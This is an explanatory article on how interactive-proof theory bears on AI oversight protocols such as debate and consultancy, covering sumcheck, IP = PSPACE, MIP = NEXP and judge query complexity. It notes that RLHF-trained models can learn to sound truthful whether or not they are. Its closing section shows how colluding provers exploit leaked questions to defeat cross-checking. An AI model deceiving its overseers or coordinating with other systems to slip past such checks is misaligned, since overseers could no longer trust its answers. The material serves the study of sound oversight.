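# How interaction rounds and prover isolation shape the power of AI oversight protocols

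## Provers, verifiers and the kinds of problem they can check

Scalable oversight is the problem of judging work that the judge could not have done. In AI research, the work comes from systems that know more, or can compute more, than the people supervising them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *Computational Complexity Theory*, describes the goal as correctly rewarding the behaviour people want from an AI system even when they cannot efficiently judge that behaviour.

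The problem arises from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score or rank a language model's outputs and training pushes the model towards whatever scores well. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell a true answer from a false one that sounds right, the model learns to sound truthful whether or not it is. They trace the term "scalable oversight" to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues.

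Many proposals use AI to help check AI systems, but the helper may be no more trustworthy than the system under review. A version of this problem has been part of complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, since 1985. Researchers study how much a weak but honest party can learn by questioning a powerful party that may lie.

### Debate and consultancy

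In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge. Two systems see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge decides which system said the most true and useful things, and that system wins and the other loses.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The full set of considerations could fill a book, but the debate follows a single line of argument, so the judge has only one small claim to assess at the end. The board game Go is similar. A novice cannot tell whether a strong program's move is good, but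 can count the score after two copies of the program play the game out. The design depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that only experiment can settle whether this holds in a given setting.

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, which has no opposing debater, as a baseline for their debate experiments. The judge sees two possible answers. A single expert, the consultant, argues for one of them, chosen at random, and so defends the wrong answer half the time. The judge and consultant take turns until the judge chooses to stop. The consultant may write twice as much per turn as a debater, so that both designs have the same amount of argument per round. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, with one expert, one non-expert and no one to challenge the expert. An ordinary RLHF model, by contrast, might be right far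 more than half the time and might mislead only by accident.

### What an interactive proof guarantees

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and independently László Babai, formalized this sort of questioning in 1985. An interactive proof is a conversation between two parties about a claim, such as "these two networks have different shapes". The verifier is honest, can toss coins, and has limited computing time. The prover has unlimited computing power and may say anything. At the end, the verifier accepts or rejects the claim. In debate and consultancy, the judge is the verifier, and each debater or consultant is a prover.

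The rules of the conversation, the protocol, must have two properties:

- Completeness: if the claim is true, a prover that follows the rules gets the verifier to accept with high probability, by convention at least 2/3.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, no prover gets the verifier to accept except with a small, stated probability, by convention at most 1/3.

The exact thresholds matter little, because the verifier can repeat the conversation with new coin flips to make both kinds of error arbitrarily rare. Completeness concerns one prover that knows the truth and plays well, while soundness covers every possible strategy of deception, including those nobody has thought of. This breadth is a large part of the appeal for AI oversight, because designers cannot list in advance every way a capable model might mislead them.

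A turn is one message, and a round is one exchange in which each party may speak once, so a question and its answer make two turns and one round. Some papers use the terms differently. Irving and colleagues, for example, count each statement in a debate as a round, so the numbers of rounds in different sources may not be directly comparable.

A message is public if every party sees it, and private if only the sender and the recipient do. With a single prover, the distinction doesn't matter because both the prover and the verifier see every message. With two provers, it determines what each can know about the other's answers. Michael and colleagues used both kinds of message. Their debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, and afterwards everyone read everything.

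In Babai's version of the theory, the verifier shows the prover every coin flip. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff let the verifier hide its flips, so the prover sees a question but not the random choices behind it.

### Six classes of problem

Complexity theorists measure how much a protocol can achieve using classes of yes-or-no problems, based on how the work needed to answer them grows with the input size *n*. They count a method as fast if its running time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than *n* to some fixed power. Doubling the input size multiplies a running time of *n*³ by eight, whereas adding a single symbol to the input is enough to double a running time of 2ⁿ.

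| Class | What puts a problem in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | A computer can answer in polynomial time | Is this number prime? |
| NP | Every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time | Does this social network contain *k* people who are all friends with one another? |
| PSPACE | A computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Can the first player force a win from this Go position within a set number of moves? |
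| EXP | A computer can answer in exponential time | Will this program stop within *k* steps, where *k* is a number in ordinary digits? |
| NEXP | Every "yes" has a proof, perhaps exponentially long, that a computer can check in exponential time | A short program describes a gigantic road map. Does some route visit every town exactly once? |
| RE | A computer can confirm every "yes" eventually, with no limit on the wait | Will this program ever stop? |

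Irving and colleagues read P and NP as two levels of supervision. P corresponds to questions the judge can answer alone, and NP to questions where the judge can recognise a good answer once somebody produces it. For example, a person who could never program a robot to do a backflip can still tell whether it did one. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 people on Facebook who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, which a computer can do almost instantly, but nobody knows a method for finding such a group that is much faster than trying every possible one.

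Whether P and NP are different was still an open question when Fortnow wrote that post on 3 December 2026, but AI systems had by then settled some related questions. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) discusses OpenAI's proof that 3-SAT, the standard NP problem, does not need exponential time, though the new method still takes longer than polynomial time. Anthropic then proved an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow concludes that this proof offers no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes.

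The problems in the last rows of the table are far beyond what a judge could check by reading. A program and a thirty-digit deadline fit on a page, but running the program to see whether it stops in time could take nearly 10³⁰ steps. Without the deadline, this becomes the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve correctly in every case. A judge who keeps running the program will eventually see it stop if it does, but can never confirm by waiting that it will run forever.

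Each class contains the one before it:

P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXP ⊆ NEXP ⊆ RE

A computer that can answer a question quickly doesn't need a proof, so NP contains P, and NEXP contains EXP for the same reason. PSPACE contains NP because a computer with polynomial memory can try every short proof in turn, reusing the same space. A machine with that much memory has only exponentially many possible states, so it must either finish within exponential time or loop forever, which means EXP contains PSPACE. RE contains NEXP because a computer can search through all possible proofs, including long ones.

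It is much harder to show that the classes differ. Researchers have proved that EXP contains problems outside P, according to Nautilus' *A Short Guide to Hard Problems*. They have also proved that NEXP is larger than NP and that RE is larger than NEXP. No one has proved that any two neighbouring classes from P up to NEXP differ. Most theorists believe that all five classes differ, but no one has ruled out that even P and PSPACE are the same.

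### A worked example: proving that two graphs differ

A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by supplying the renaming, which the verifier can check line by line, so the problem of deciding whether two graphs are isomorphic is in NP. Babai (2018), in *Groups, Graphs, Algorithms*, described it as one of the few natural problems whose complexity is unsettled, since it has no known polynomial-time algorithm but is not expected to be among the hardest problems in NP. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection of AI-produced results as of October 2026, lists no polynomial-time algorithm for it.

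Proving that two graphs are *not* isomorphic looks much harder. The obvious proof shows that every renaming of the points fails to turn one graph into the other, but graphs of only 20 points have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ renamings. Nobody knows a proof that is short for every pair. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found that a prover can instead convince a verifier through a conversation.

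Take a small case. One graph is a hexagon, six points in a single loop. The other is a pair of separate triangles. Both have six points and six lines, with two lines meeting at every point, so simple counting does not tell them apart. The prover claims that they are not isomorphic, and the protocol runs as follows:

1. The verifier tosses a coin in secret and picks the hexagon on heads, the triangles on tails.
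2. It shuffles the names of the six points, with all 720 orders equally likely, and sends the prover the resulting list of lines.
3. The prover replies with the graph that it thinks the verifier picked.
4. The verifier accepts if the reply matches the coin.

The claim is true here, and an honest prover never fails. Renaming the points leaves the hexagon as one loop and the triangles as two separate pieces, so the prover can always tell which graph it received. This may take enormous computing power for large graphs, but the theory assumes the prover has it. The verifier only tosses coins, shuffles names and compares two words.

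Now suppose the prover is lying, and both graphs are hexagons with their points named in different orders. Six named points can form exactly 60 different hexagons, and shuffling either graph produces each of them with probability 1/60. The list the prover receives therefore carries no information about the coin, so the prover guesses correctly half the time, whatever its strategy and however much computing power it has.

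An error probability of one half is too high, so the verifier repeats the test with a new coin flip and a new shuffle. A lying prover survives *k* tests with probability 1/2ᵏ, which is about 0.8% for seven tests and less than one in a million for twenty. The verifier can run the tests in parallel, sending seven shuffled graphs in one message and receiving seven replies in the next, so the whole proof still takes a single round.

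This protocol works only if the coin stays hidden. A prover that saw it could answer every test correctly, and the verifier would accept any false claim. However, Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed in 1986 that hidden coins are unnecessary when there is only one prover. For any protocol that uses them, another decides the same problem with visible coins and at most two more rounds. The second protocol has to be designed differently, because simply revealing the coin in the one above would let the prover cheat.

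### Power and accuracy

The power of a protocol is the class of problems that it can decide with completeness and soundness, which is different from a judge's accuracy in an experiment. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, people judged arguments about science-fiction stories that only the experts could read, and they chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Those results are specific to the judges, experts and stories in the experiment, and the researchers found no difference between the two designs when the language model GPT-4 took the expert's role. The bound of 1/128, by contrast, holds for every pair of isomorphic graphs and every possible prover, provided that the coins are fair and hidden.

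A protocol that is powerful in theory can still give poor accuracy in practice if the honest prover makes mistakes. Completeness assumes a prover that makes none, but Michael and colleagues attributed 46% of the errors in human debates to mistakes by the honest debater, such as missing a piece of evidence in the story. Good accuracy on one set of questions is also no evidence of soundness against a better liar. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only" and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They draw the more modest conclusion that, in principle, the judge's limits need not be what limits the system.

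The graph protocol needed one prover and one round. With polynomially many rounds, a single prover can convince the verifier of the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, and two provers who cannot communicate can do the same for any problem in NEXP. Two provers certainly let the verifier check more problems than a written proof does, because NEXP is provably larger than NP. The gain from a longer exchange with one prover depends on the unproven belief that NP and PSPACE differ. What does the verifier gain from lengthening the exchange, from adding provers, and from keeping them apart? How much of that gain remains when the provers are copies of one neural network, which may give matching answers without exchanging a message?

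## Theorems on rounds: what a longer exchange adds

With one prover, a verifier that may ask fifty questions can check no more kinds of problem than a verifier that may ask one. Extra questions add power only when their number grows with the size of the problem, and then they seem to add a great deal. In debate, by contrast, every extra turn between the two opposed provers lets the judge check more kinds of problem, as far as anyone knows.

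### One prover and a fixed number of rounds

Babai named the verifier Arthur and the prover Merlin. In the shortest useful version of the game, Arthur tosses coins in the open, Merlin replies once, and Arthur decides. AM is the class of problems that Arthur can settle this way. In the 1980s Babai and Shlomo Moran proved that AM contains everything Arthur could settle in any number of rounds fixed in advance. The same holds for verifiers that hide their coins, because Goldwasser and Sipser's conversion to visible coins only adds rounds that Babai and Moran's method can remove.

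The method shortens the conversation by changing its order. Suppose Merlin sends a message, Arthur tosses coins, and Merlin sends a second message. If Arthur tossed first, Merlin could send both messages together. But Merlin would then see the coins before choosing his first message, and could pick one that suited them.

Arthur can guard against this by tossing more coins. Suppose the first message is 10 bits long, so Merlin has 1,024 to choose from, and a false claim passes a test with probability at most 1/2 whichever message he sends. Arthur tosses coins for 20 independent tests and requires the same first message to pass them all. If the claim is false, any particular message does so with probability at most 1/2²⁰, so the chance that any of the 1,024 does is at most 1,024/2²⁰, or 1 in 1,024. For almost every outcome of the coins, Merlin has no message that works, so seeing the coins early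 doesn't help him.

Reordering makes the later messages 20 times as long, because the rest of the conversation has to run separately for each of the 20 tests. The number of tests must also grow with the length of Merlin's first message, so each reordering can roughly square the length of the whole conversation. An exchange of 100 bits could grow to about 10⁴ bits, then 10⁸, then 10¹⁶. After any fixed number of reorderings, the length is still polynomial in the size of the problem. If the number of rounds grows with the problem, the length is no longer polynomial, and Arthur cannot even read the messages.

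AM equals NP if certain problems need very large circuits, an assumption that many theorists accept but nobody has proved. If the assumption holds, a verifier that asks one prover a fixed number of questions can check only what it could have checked from a written proof.

### One prover and many rounds

At the end of 1989, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found the protocol now known as sumcheck. Its number of rounds grows with the size of the problem, which lets it do something a short exchange apparently cannot. The prover claims a value for the sum of a polynomial over every way of setting its variables to 0 or 1. With *n* variables, the sum has 2ⁿ terms, far too many for the verifier to add up.

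Such sums are useful because they can count the inputs that make a logical formula true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the formula can be written as a polynomial: "*x* and *y*" becomes *x*·*y*, "not *x*" becomes 1 − *x*, and "*x* or *y*" becomes 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). The polynomial equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 otherwise, so adding it up over all 0/1 inputs gives the count.

A small example uses the polynomial *g* = *x*₁·*x*₂ + *x*₃. All arithmetic uses the numbers 0 to 96 and keeps only the remainder after division by 97. Because 97 is prime, these numbers form a field, where two different straight lines meet in at most one point. The true sum of *g* over its eight 0/1 inputs is 6.

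In the first round, the prover leaves *x*₁ as an unknown *X* and sums *g* over the other two variables. An honest prover gets 2*X* + 2. The verifier checks that the values at *X* = 0 and *X* = 1, which are 2 and 4, add up to the claimed 6. It then replaces *X* with a random number from 0 to 96. If it draws 5, 2*X* + 2 equals 12, and the prover must now defend the claim that *g*, with *x*₁ set to 5, sums to 12 over the remaining variables. They repeat these steps for *x*₂ in the second round and *x*₃ in the third.

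A lying prover that claims 7 needs a line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 7, such as 3*X* + 2. The table shows both provers facing the same random draws.

| Round | Honest prover sends | Lying prover sends | Verifier draws | Honest prover's next claim | Lying prover's next claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2*X* + 2 | 3*X* + 2 | 5 | 12 | 17 |
| 2 | 10*X* + 1 | 15*X* + 1 | 20 | 7 | 10 |
| 3 | *X* + 3 | 4*X* + 3 | 50 | 53 | 9 |

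At the end, the verifier computes *g*(5, 20, 50) itself. The result is 150, or 53 modulo 97, so the verifier accepts the honest prover and rejects the liar.

The liar's line 3*X* + 2 agrees with the honest line 2*X* + 2 only at *X* = 0. The verifier draws 0 with probability 1/97, in which case the false claim becomes true and the prover can answer honestly from then on. Otherwise the claim is still false, and the prover must lie again. Over three rounds, the best possible liar escapes with probability 1 − (96/97)³, or about 3.1%. A larger field lowers this probability, to about three in a billion for a prime near one billion. The verifier must also reject any message that isn't a straight line, since a curve of high enough degree could meet the honest line at many points.

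This works because of the order of the messages. A prover that knew the first draw would be 5 could send 45*X* + 78. This line's values at 0 and 1 add up to 7, as the lie requires, and its value at 5 is 12, the same as the honest line's, so later checks would not expose the lie. The verifier must therefore reveal its three numbers one at a time. Each round then gives it one more answer that the prover chose before seeing the next number.

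Sumcheck also avoids a problem with the more obvious way to check a big sum, which is to split it in two. If the total is false, at least one half is false. Checking both halves doubles the work every round, while checking one at random may miss the lie each time. A dishonest prover can keep the error in a single term, so after 20 splits the verifier finds it with a probability of only about one in a million. Sumcheck instead draws a random *X* from the whole field, which mixes the two halves so that a lie in either one shows up at almost every point.

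Adi Shamir extended the method to all of PSPACE within weeks. Problems in PSPACE can be written as formulas that alternate between "there is" and "for every", like a game in which one side has a winning move for every reply. "For every" becomes the product of the formula's values at 0 and 1, and "there is" becomes the expression for "or" applied to the same two values. Each of these steps can double the degree of the polynomial, which would make the prover's messages exponentially long. The standard proof avoids this by repeatedly replacing *x*² with *x*, which doesn't change the polynomial's value when *x* is 0 or 1. These replacements require extra rounds, bringing the total to about *n*² for a formula of length *n*.

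PSPACE is also the upper limit on what one prover can prove interactively. A machine with polynomial memory can compute a verifier's chance of accepting by going through every possible conversation, averaging over the verifier's coins and taking the prover's best reply at each turn. It needs to remember only the conversation it is currently exploring. Theorists write the result as IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems that can be proved this way. Fortnow (2026) notes in *Open No More* that the proof does not relativise, meaning that it can fail if the parties can consult an oracle.

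For a computation that takes *T* steps and *S* bits of memory, the prover in the original protocols needs time at least 2 to the power of a constant times *S* log *S*, according to Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) in *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE*. They call these proof systems "completely impractical". Their protocol keeps the prover's time polynomial in *T* and the verifier's polynomial in *n*, for computations that use polynomial memory and take up to about *n* to the power of log *n* steps. This step limit is larger than any polynomial but far smaller than the exponential number of steps that a PSPACE computation may take.

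### Two opposed provers

Debate reaches the same limit without polynomials or randomness. In their complexity analysis, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm *H* that reads the question and the debaters' statements and gives a verdict. The debaters have unlimited computing power, and each sees everything the other writes.

If only Alice speaks, the judge can answer questions of the form "is there a statement *x* that *H* accepts?", which make up the class NP. If Bob may reply, the question becomes "is there an *x* such that, for every reply *y*, *H* still decides for Alice?" Suppose Alice claims that some circuit with at most 1,000 gates does the same job as a much larger one, and she writes out the small circuit. Bob wins if he can name an input on which the two circuits give different outputs, which the judge can check by running both on that input.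 Without Bob, the judge would have to search an enormous number of inputs for a difference that might occur on just one of them.

The phrases "there is" and "for every" are quantifiers, and each turn adds one. Complexity theorists sort problems by how many alternating quantifiers they need, and call the resulting classes the polynomial hierarchy. P is level 0, NP is level 1, and the circuit question is at level 2. A debate with a fixed number *n* of statements can decide exactly the questions at level *n*, written Σ*ₙ*P. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate can decide exactly the questions in PSPACE. In 1981, Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer published the corresponding theorem about machines that alternate between the two quantifiers.

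| Length of the exchange | One prover | Two opposed provers who see everything |
|---|---|---|
| One statement, judged without coins | NP | NP |
| A fixed number *n* of turns, at least two | AM, whatever *n* is | Level *n* of the polynomial hierarchy |
| Polynomially many turns | PSPACE | PSPACE |

Bob's objections in a debate serve the same purpose as a verifier's random questions to a single prover. If a verifier tosses no coins, a single prover can predict every question and write out the entire conversation in advance, so even a very long exchange can prove only claims in NP. Alice cannot do this in a debate, because Bob chooses his objections after reading what she wrote.

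Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting primes. There are 82,025 primes below 2²⁰ (a little over a million). Suppose Alice says 82,026. The judge asks her to split her count between the lower and upper halves of the range. The true figures are 43,390 and 38,635, so at least one of hers must be wrong, and Bob points out a wrong one. Alice then splits her count for that half, and the process repeats. After 20 challenges they are arguing about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge's only other work is checking additions. If Alice had given the right total, she could have answered every challenge truthfully and won.

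The same procedure settles a dispute over a long deterministic computation if the machine's full state is short enough to write down. Alice gives the state at the halfway point, Bob picks the half he says is wrong, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single step. Chen and colleagues also break a long computation into shorter ones, but their protocol has no Bob to point out the false piece. A random sample would usually miss one false piece among many, so much of their protocol serves to make a cheating prover's claims false in many places at once.

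In exchanges of polynomial length, the second prover simplifies the judge's work and removes the small chance of accepting a lie, but it does not enlarge the class of problems the judge can decide. The classes differ in shorter exchanges, assuming that the levels of the polynomial hierarchy are distinct, which is believed but unproved.

If P equalled NP, the judge could quickly work out whether Bob had a winning final reply, so the last turn would be unnecessary. The judge could then remove the turn before it in the same way, and so on until no turns remained. Each removal makes the remaining computation longer, as in Babai and Moran's method, so this works only for debates with a fixed number of turns. A proof that any two levels differ would therefore also prove P ≠ NP.

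The AI-generated proofs of autumn 2026 did not change this. Fortnow wrote in October that none of OpenAI's new results brought P versus NP closer to an answer, and the *OpenAI Math Collection* lists no separation of the hierarchy's levels from one another or from PSPACE. Separating the whole hierarchy from PSPACE would also separate P from PSPACE, another open problem. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported that his confidence in P ≠ NP fell from 97% to 95% after AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and rose to 96% after they proved its algebraic counterpart.

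Some structural evidence suggests that one prover with a fixed number of rounds is weaker than a debate. AM lies within the second stage of the hierarchy, among problems that a two-turn debate can settle if the side arguing "no" speaks first. Longer debates can settle problems outside this stage unless the hierarchy collapses. With polynomially many rounds, one prover is enough for every problem in the hierarchy, because Seinosuke Toda proved, as Computational Complexity recounts, that all of these problems reduce to counting, and sumcheck verifies counts.

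### Choosing the length of a debate

Under these results, going from four questions to eight with a single consultant doesn't change the class of problems the judge can decide in theory, but going from four statements to eight in a debate should enlarge it. Cutting a debate short can also reverse its result. In the holiday debate, Alice's remark about the passport switches the judge's choice from Bali to Alaska, and Bob's reply switches it back.

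Irving and colleagues therefore have the debate continue until one debater resigns, believing that no further statement could change the judge's mind, rather than letting the judge end it once they feel sure. A fixed limit gives one side the last word even if the other has an answer.

A debate can still need few turns, because each challenge halves the range in dispute. Doubling the range of numbers, or the number of steps in a computation, therefore adds only one challenge. Longer statements reduce the number of turns further. If Alice gives 1,024 subtotals at once instead of two, Bob can narrow a million numbers to about a thousand with his first challenge and to a single number with his second. This takes two challenges instead of 20, but the judge has to add up 1,024 figures each time.

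A similar tradeoff limits the advice about consultancy. Babai and Moran's collapse reduces the number of rounds by making the messages much longer, and a person may find eight short answers easier to follow than one very long one. The theorem shows only that a larger fixed number of questions wouldn't let the judge solve a new class of problems, so extra questions could still improve a real judge's accuracy.

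### How much the judge has to read

A debate can be long without requiring the judge to read much. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measure the reading separately from the debate's length. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge must inspect to reach the right answer on every input, however the dishonest debater plays. The count includes bits of both the question and the transcript, and the debaters can write any amount.

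The main tool is a short protocol for disputes about circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which combines two bits into one by a simple rule such as AND or OR. Everyone knows the circuit's wiring and its input. Alice argues that the circuit outputs 0, and Bob argues that it outputs 1.

1. Alice writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob either accepts her values or names one gate. He can name a gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs, or the output gate if Alice gave it the value 1.
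3. The judge reads the number of the gate that Bob named, Alice's value for that gate, and the values of its two inputs. If an input comes directly from the question, the judge reads the question itself.
4. Bob wins if the gate is wrong or if it is the output gate with value 1. Otherwise Alice wins.

If the true output is 0, Alice can write the correct value at every gate, and Bob has nothing to point to. If the true output is 1, Bob always has something to point to. If every gate's value follows from its inputs, the output value is 1, and Bob names the output gate. If Alice writes 0 there instead, at least one gate's value doesn't follow from its inputs, and Bob can name that gate.

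Suppose a circuit with two gates computes "(*x*₁ and *x*₂) or *x*₃". On the input 1, 1, 0, the true output is 1. If Alice assigns 1 to the AND gate and 0 to the OR gate, Bob names the OR gate. If she assigns 0 to both, he names the AND gate, and the judge sees that both of its inputs are 1.

For a circuit with 2²⁰ gates, Alice writes 1,048,576 bits. Bob names a gate with 20 bits, and the judge reads those plus three more to check the gate, for a total of 23. In general, the judge reads log₂(circuit size) + 3 bits, so doubling the size of the circuit adds one bit.

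The debaters could instead walk through the circuit from the output back to the input. Alice says the output gate's value is 0, and Bob says it is 1. If it is an AND gate, Alice names an input to it that she says is 0; if it is an OR gate, Bob names an input that he says is 1. They then argue about the gate that feeds that input, and continue until they reach a bit of the question. The judge reads one bit for each layer, plus the bit at the end. For a circuit with 2²⁰ gates arranged in 1,024 layers, that could mean 1,025 bits. The judge reads all of the many short turns in this version, but almost nothing of the two messages in the first version, one of which is very long.

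Brown-Cohen and colleagues then apply the first protocol to the judge's own work. Any problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-length debate with a polynomial-time judge, and a polynomial-size circuit can carry out that judge's computation. After the ordinary debate, Alice writes out every step of this computation, and Bob points to a mistake. If the judge's circuit has a billion gates, the real judge reads 33 bits.

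It follows that a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the length of the input, can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. These are the problems that a machine with polynomial memory can solve if it also receives a polynomial-length hint, which may depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself. The proof that the judge can decide no other problems uses the fact that a judge who reads so few bits could only ever look at polynomially many places. The debaters can therefore skip every round in which the judge would never look at either side's bit, and the hint can be a polynomial-size table listing what the judge does in each case.

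No protocol can do much better. A judge who reads *k* bits, choosing each position based on the bits already read, has fewer than 2*ᵏ* positions it could ever read. If the answer depends on all *n* input bits, those positions must include every one of them, so with a million input bits the judge has to read at least 20. A judge who can toss coins and may be wrong a third of the time must still read at least log *n* − 3 bits.

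In their conclusion, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the judge needs to read "around 20" bits of a million-bit input, however hard the problem is. That matches the lower bound, but their general upper bound is higher. The judge reads about 43 bits if its circuit has *n*² gates, where *n* is the input length, and about 63 if it has *n*³ gates. Both are still tiny fractions of the input.

It may also be very hard to prove that an everyday computational problem requires more than the minimum number of bits. Proving that some problem in NP needs at least log *n* + 6 bits would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity, because it would imply that any circuit for the problem needs at least 8*n* gates. The best bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite for an explicit problem of this kind is about 5*n*, from 2002.

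For a human judge, the number of bits is only part of the work. The judge can check a gate in a moment because its rule is fixed and everyone agrees on it, but may need an hour to understand a single step in an argument about economic policy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models show the same logarithmic pattern.

The theorems give both debaters unlimited computing power, so they assume the debaters can do whatever work the debate requires. Alice must compute every gate correctly, and Bob must be able to find a single error among a million values. In a debate about a PSPACE problem, both must first play perfectly in a game that may have exponentially many possible continuations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem whether a judge could still read so little if the debaters' power were limited.

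## Theorems on isolation: what separating the provers adds

A verifier that asks each of two isolated provers a single question can check every problem in NEXP. With one prover, it can check only problems in PSPACE, however long the questioning lasts. The two-prover result holds even if the provers are allies who planned a shared lie in advance, as long as neither learns what the verifier asked the other.

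### Why a second prover helps

Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser, in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, compare the provers to two bank robbery suspects whom Scotland Yard questions in separate rooms. Innocent suspects can back up each other's stories, but guilty ones who rehearse a story have to settle every detail in advance, because neither knows which details the other will be asked about.

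A single prover can lie more easily because each new answer only has to be consistent with the few it has already given. Suppose a short program describes a map of 2¹⁰⁰ towns, and a prover falsely claims that some route visits each town exactly once. If the verifier asks which town comes 5,000th, the prover can name any town. If the verifier then asks for the 5,001st, the prover can name a neighbour of that town. A complete written list of the route would fix every answer in advance. Since no such route exists, the list would have to repeat a town or jump between two towns that no road connects.

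Fortnow and colleagues proved that isolated provers are exactly as useful to a verifier as a table of answers, possibly exponentially long, that nobody can change once the questioning begins. Two provers, here called Carol and Dan, can stand in for the table:

1. The verifier asks Carol every question that it would have looked up.
2. It picks one of those questions at random and asks Dan the same thing.
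3. It rejects if their answers differ.

Dan hears only one question, so his answer can depend on nothing else, and his answers to all the questions he might hear form a fixed table. If Carol's answers all match the table, the verifier has in effect consulted it. If even one of her 100 answers differs from the table, she contradicts Dan with probability at least 1/100. After 459 such tests, her chance of never being caught is below 1%.

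Babai, Fortnow and Lund point out in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* that Carol and Dan may even talk between tests. Because the verifier draws new questions for each test, the limit on their success in that test holds whatever they said before it. They need to be isolated only while a test is running.

### From a fixed table to NEXP

An exponentially long table is the kind of proof that defines NEXP. Given exponential time, a computer can read the whole table, run the verifier on every possible sequence of coin flips and count the acceptances. A verifier with isolated provers therefore cannot decide problems outside NEXP.

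Babai and colleagues proved that they can take it that far. A false route may have a single error among 2¹⁰⁰ places, and a few random look-ups would almost never find it. The verifier instead uses sumcheck, which can verify a claim about a sum. For every place where the route could go wrong, the verifier's formula has a term that equals zero if the route is correct there. The route is correct everywhere exactly when the squares of all these terms add up to zero.

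In ordinary sumcheck, the verifier finishes by computing the polynomial at one random point. Here the polynomial depends on the whole route, so the verifier can't compute it and looks up a value in the table instead. The table must hold the values of a polynomial that encodes the route, at points spread over a large range of numbers, but dishonest provers might fill it with values that don't come from any such polynomial. The verifier therefore picks sets of three points that differ in only one coordinate and checks that the values in each set lie on a straight line. A table that passes enough of these tests agrees almost everywhere with a polynomial of the right kind.

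Theorists write the result as MIP = NEXP, where MIP is the class of problems that isolated provers can prove. Michael Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Wigderson introduced these proofs in 1988 for cryptography and showed that two provers can prove anything that more can. Theorists did not expect the class to be so big. Fortnow and colleagues had even found an oracle that leaves isolated provers unable to prove some claims of the form "there is no solution". MIP = NEXP therefore does not relativise, which is a problem when the judge is a human.

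In 1992, Uriel Feige and László Lovász showed that a verifier can check any problem in NEXP by asking each of two isolated provers one question, with an exponentially small chance of error. Extra rounds with two isolated provers therefore don't enlarge the class of problems the verifier can check, whereas a verifier with a single prover seems to need many rounds to get past AM.

### A worked example: the clause-and-variable game

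A small game shows how cross-checking two provers catches a lie, and how much a leak weakens the check. Three variables, *x*, *y* and *z*, can each be true or false. A clause such as "*x* or *y* or not *z*" fails for only one of the eight possible settings, here *x* false, *y* false and *z* true. There are eight such clauses, one for each setting, so every setting breaks exactly one clause. The provers, Carol and Dan, falsely claim to have a setting that satisfies all eight.

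1. The verifier picks one of the eight clauses at random and asks Carol for the values of *x*, *y* and *z*.
2. It picks one of the three variables at random and asks Dan for its value.
3. It accepts if Carol's values make the clause true and Dan's value matches hers.

Suppose Carol and Dan agree beforehand to call every variable false. This satisfies seven of the eight clauses. For the eighth, "*x* or *y* or *z*", Carol has to call at least one variable true, so she says *x* is true. One time in three, the verifier has asked Dan about *x*, and he says it is false. The verifier therefore catches them with probability 1/8 × 1/3, or 1/24.

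No plan lets isolated provers win more than 23/24 of the time, about 95.8%. Dan's answers for the three variables form a setting under which at least one clause fails. When the verifier picks that clause, Carol must either give values that fail it or contradict Dan on at least one variable. One game is a weak test, but the provers' chance of winning all of 109 independent games is below 1%.

Suppose that in half of the games, Dan learns which clause Carol received. He knows their plan, so if he learns the clause is "*x* or *y* or *z*", he also says *x* is true, and they win. Their overall chance of winning rises to 47/48, and the verifier needs 219 games.

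| How often Dan learns the clause | Best chance of winning one game | Games needed to bring cheating below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 23/24 | 109 |
| Half the time | 47/48 | 219 |
| 9 times in 10 | 239/240 | 1,103 |
| 99 times in 100 | 2,399/2,400 | 11,051 |
| Always | 1 | No number is enough |

If Dan learns the clause with probability *p*, the verifier needs roughly 110/(1 − *p*) games. The test therefore takes longer under a partial leak but still works, provided the verifier knows how large *p* might be. If half of the clauses leaked and the verifier, unaware of this, stopped after 109 games, it would accept the false claim about 10% of the time.

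The arithmetic also assumes that leaks are independent. If a single fault, such as a shared log file, exposes every question in half of all sessions and none in the rest, Carol and Dan get away with their lie in at least half of the sessions, however many games each session contains.

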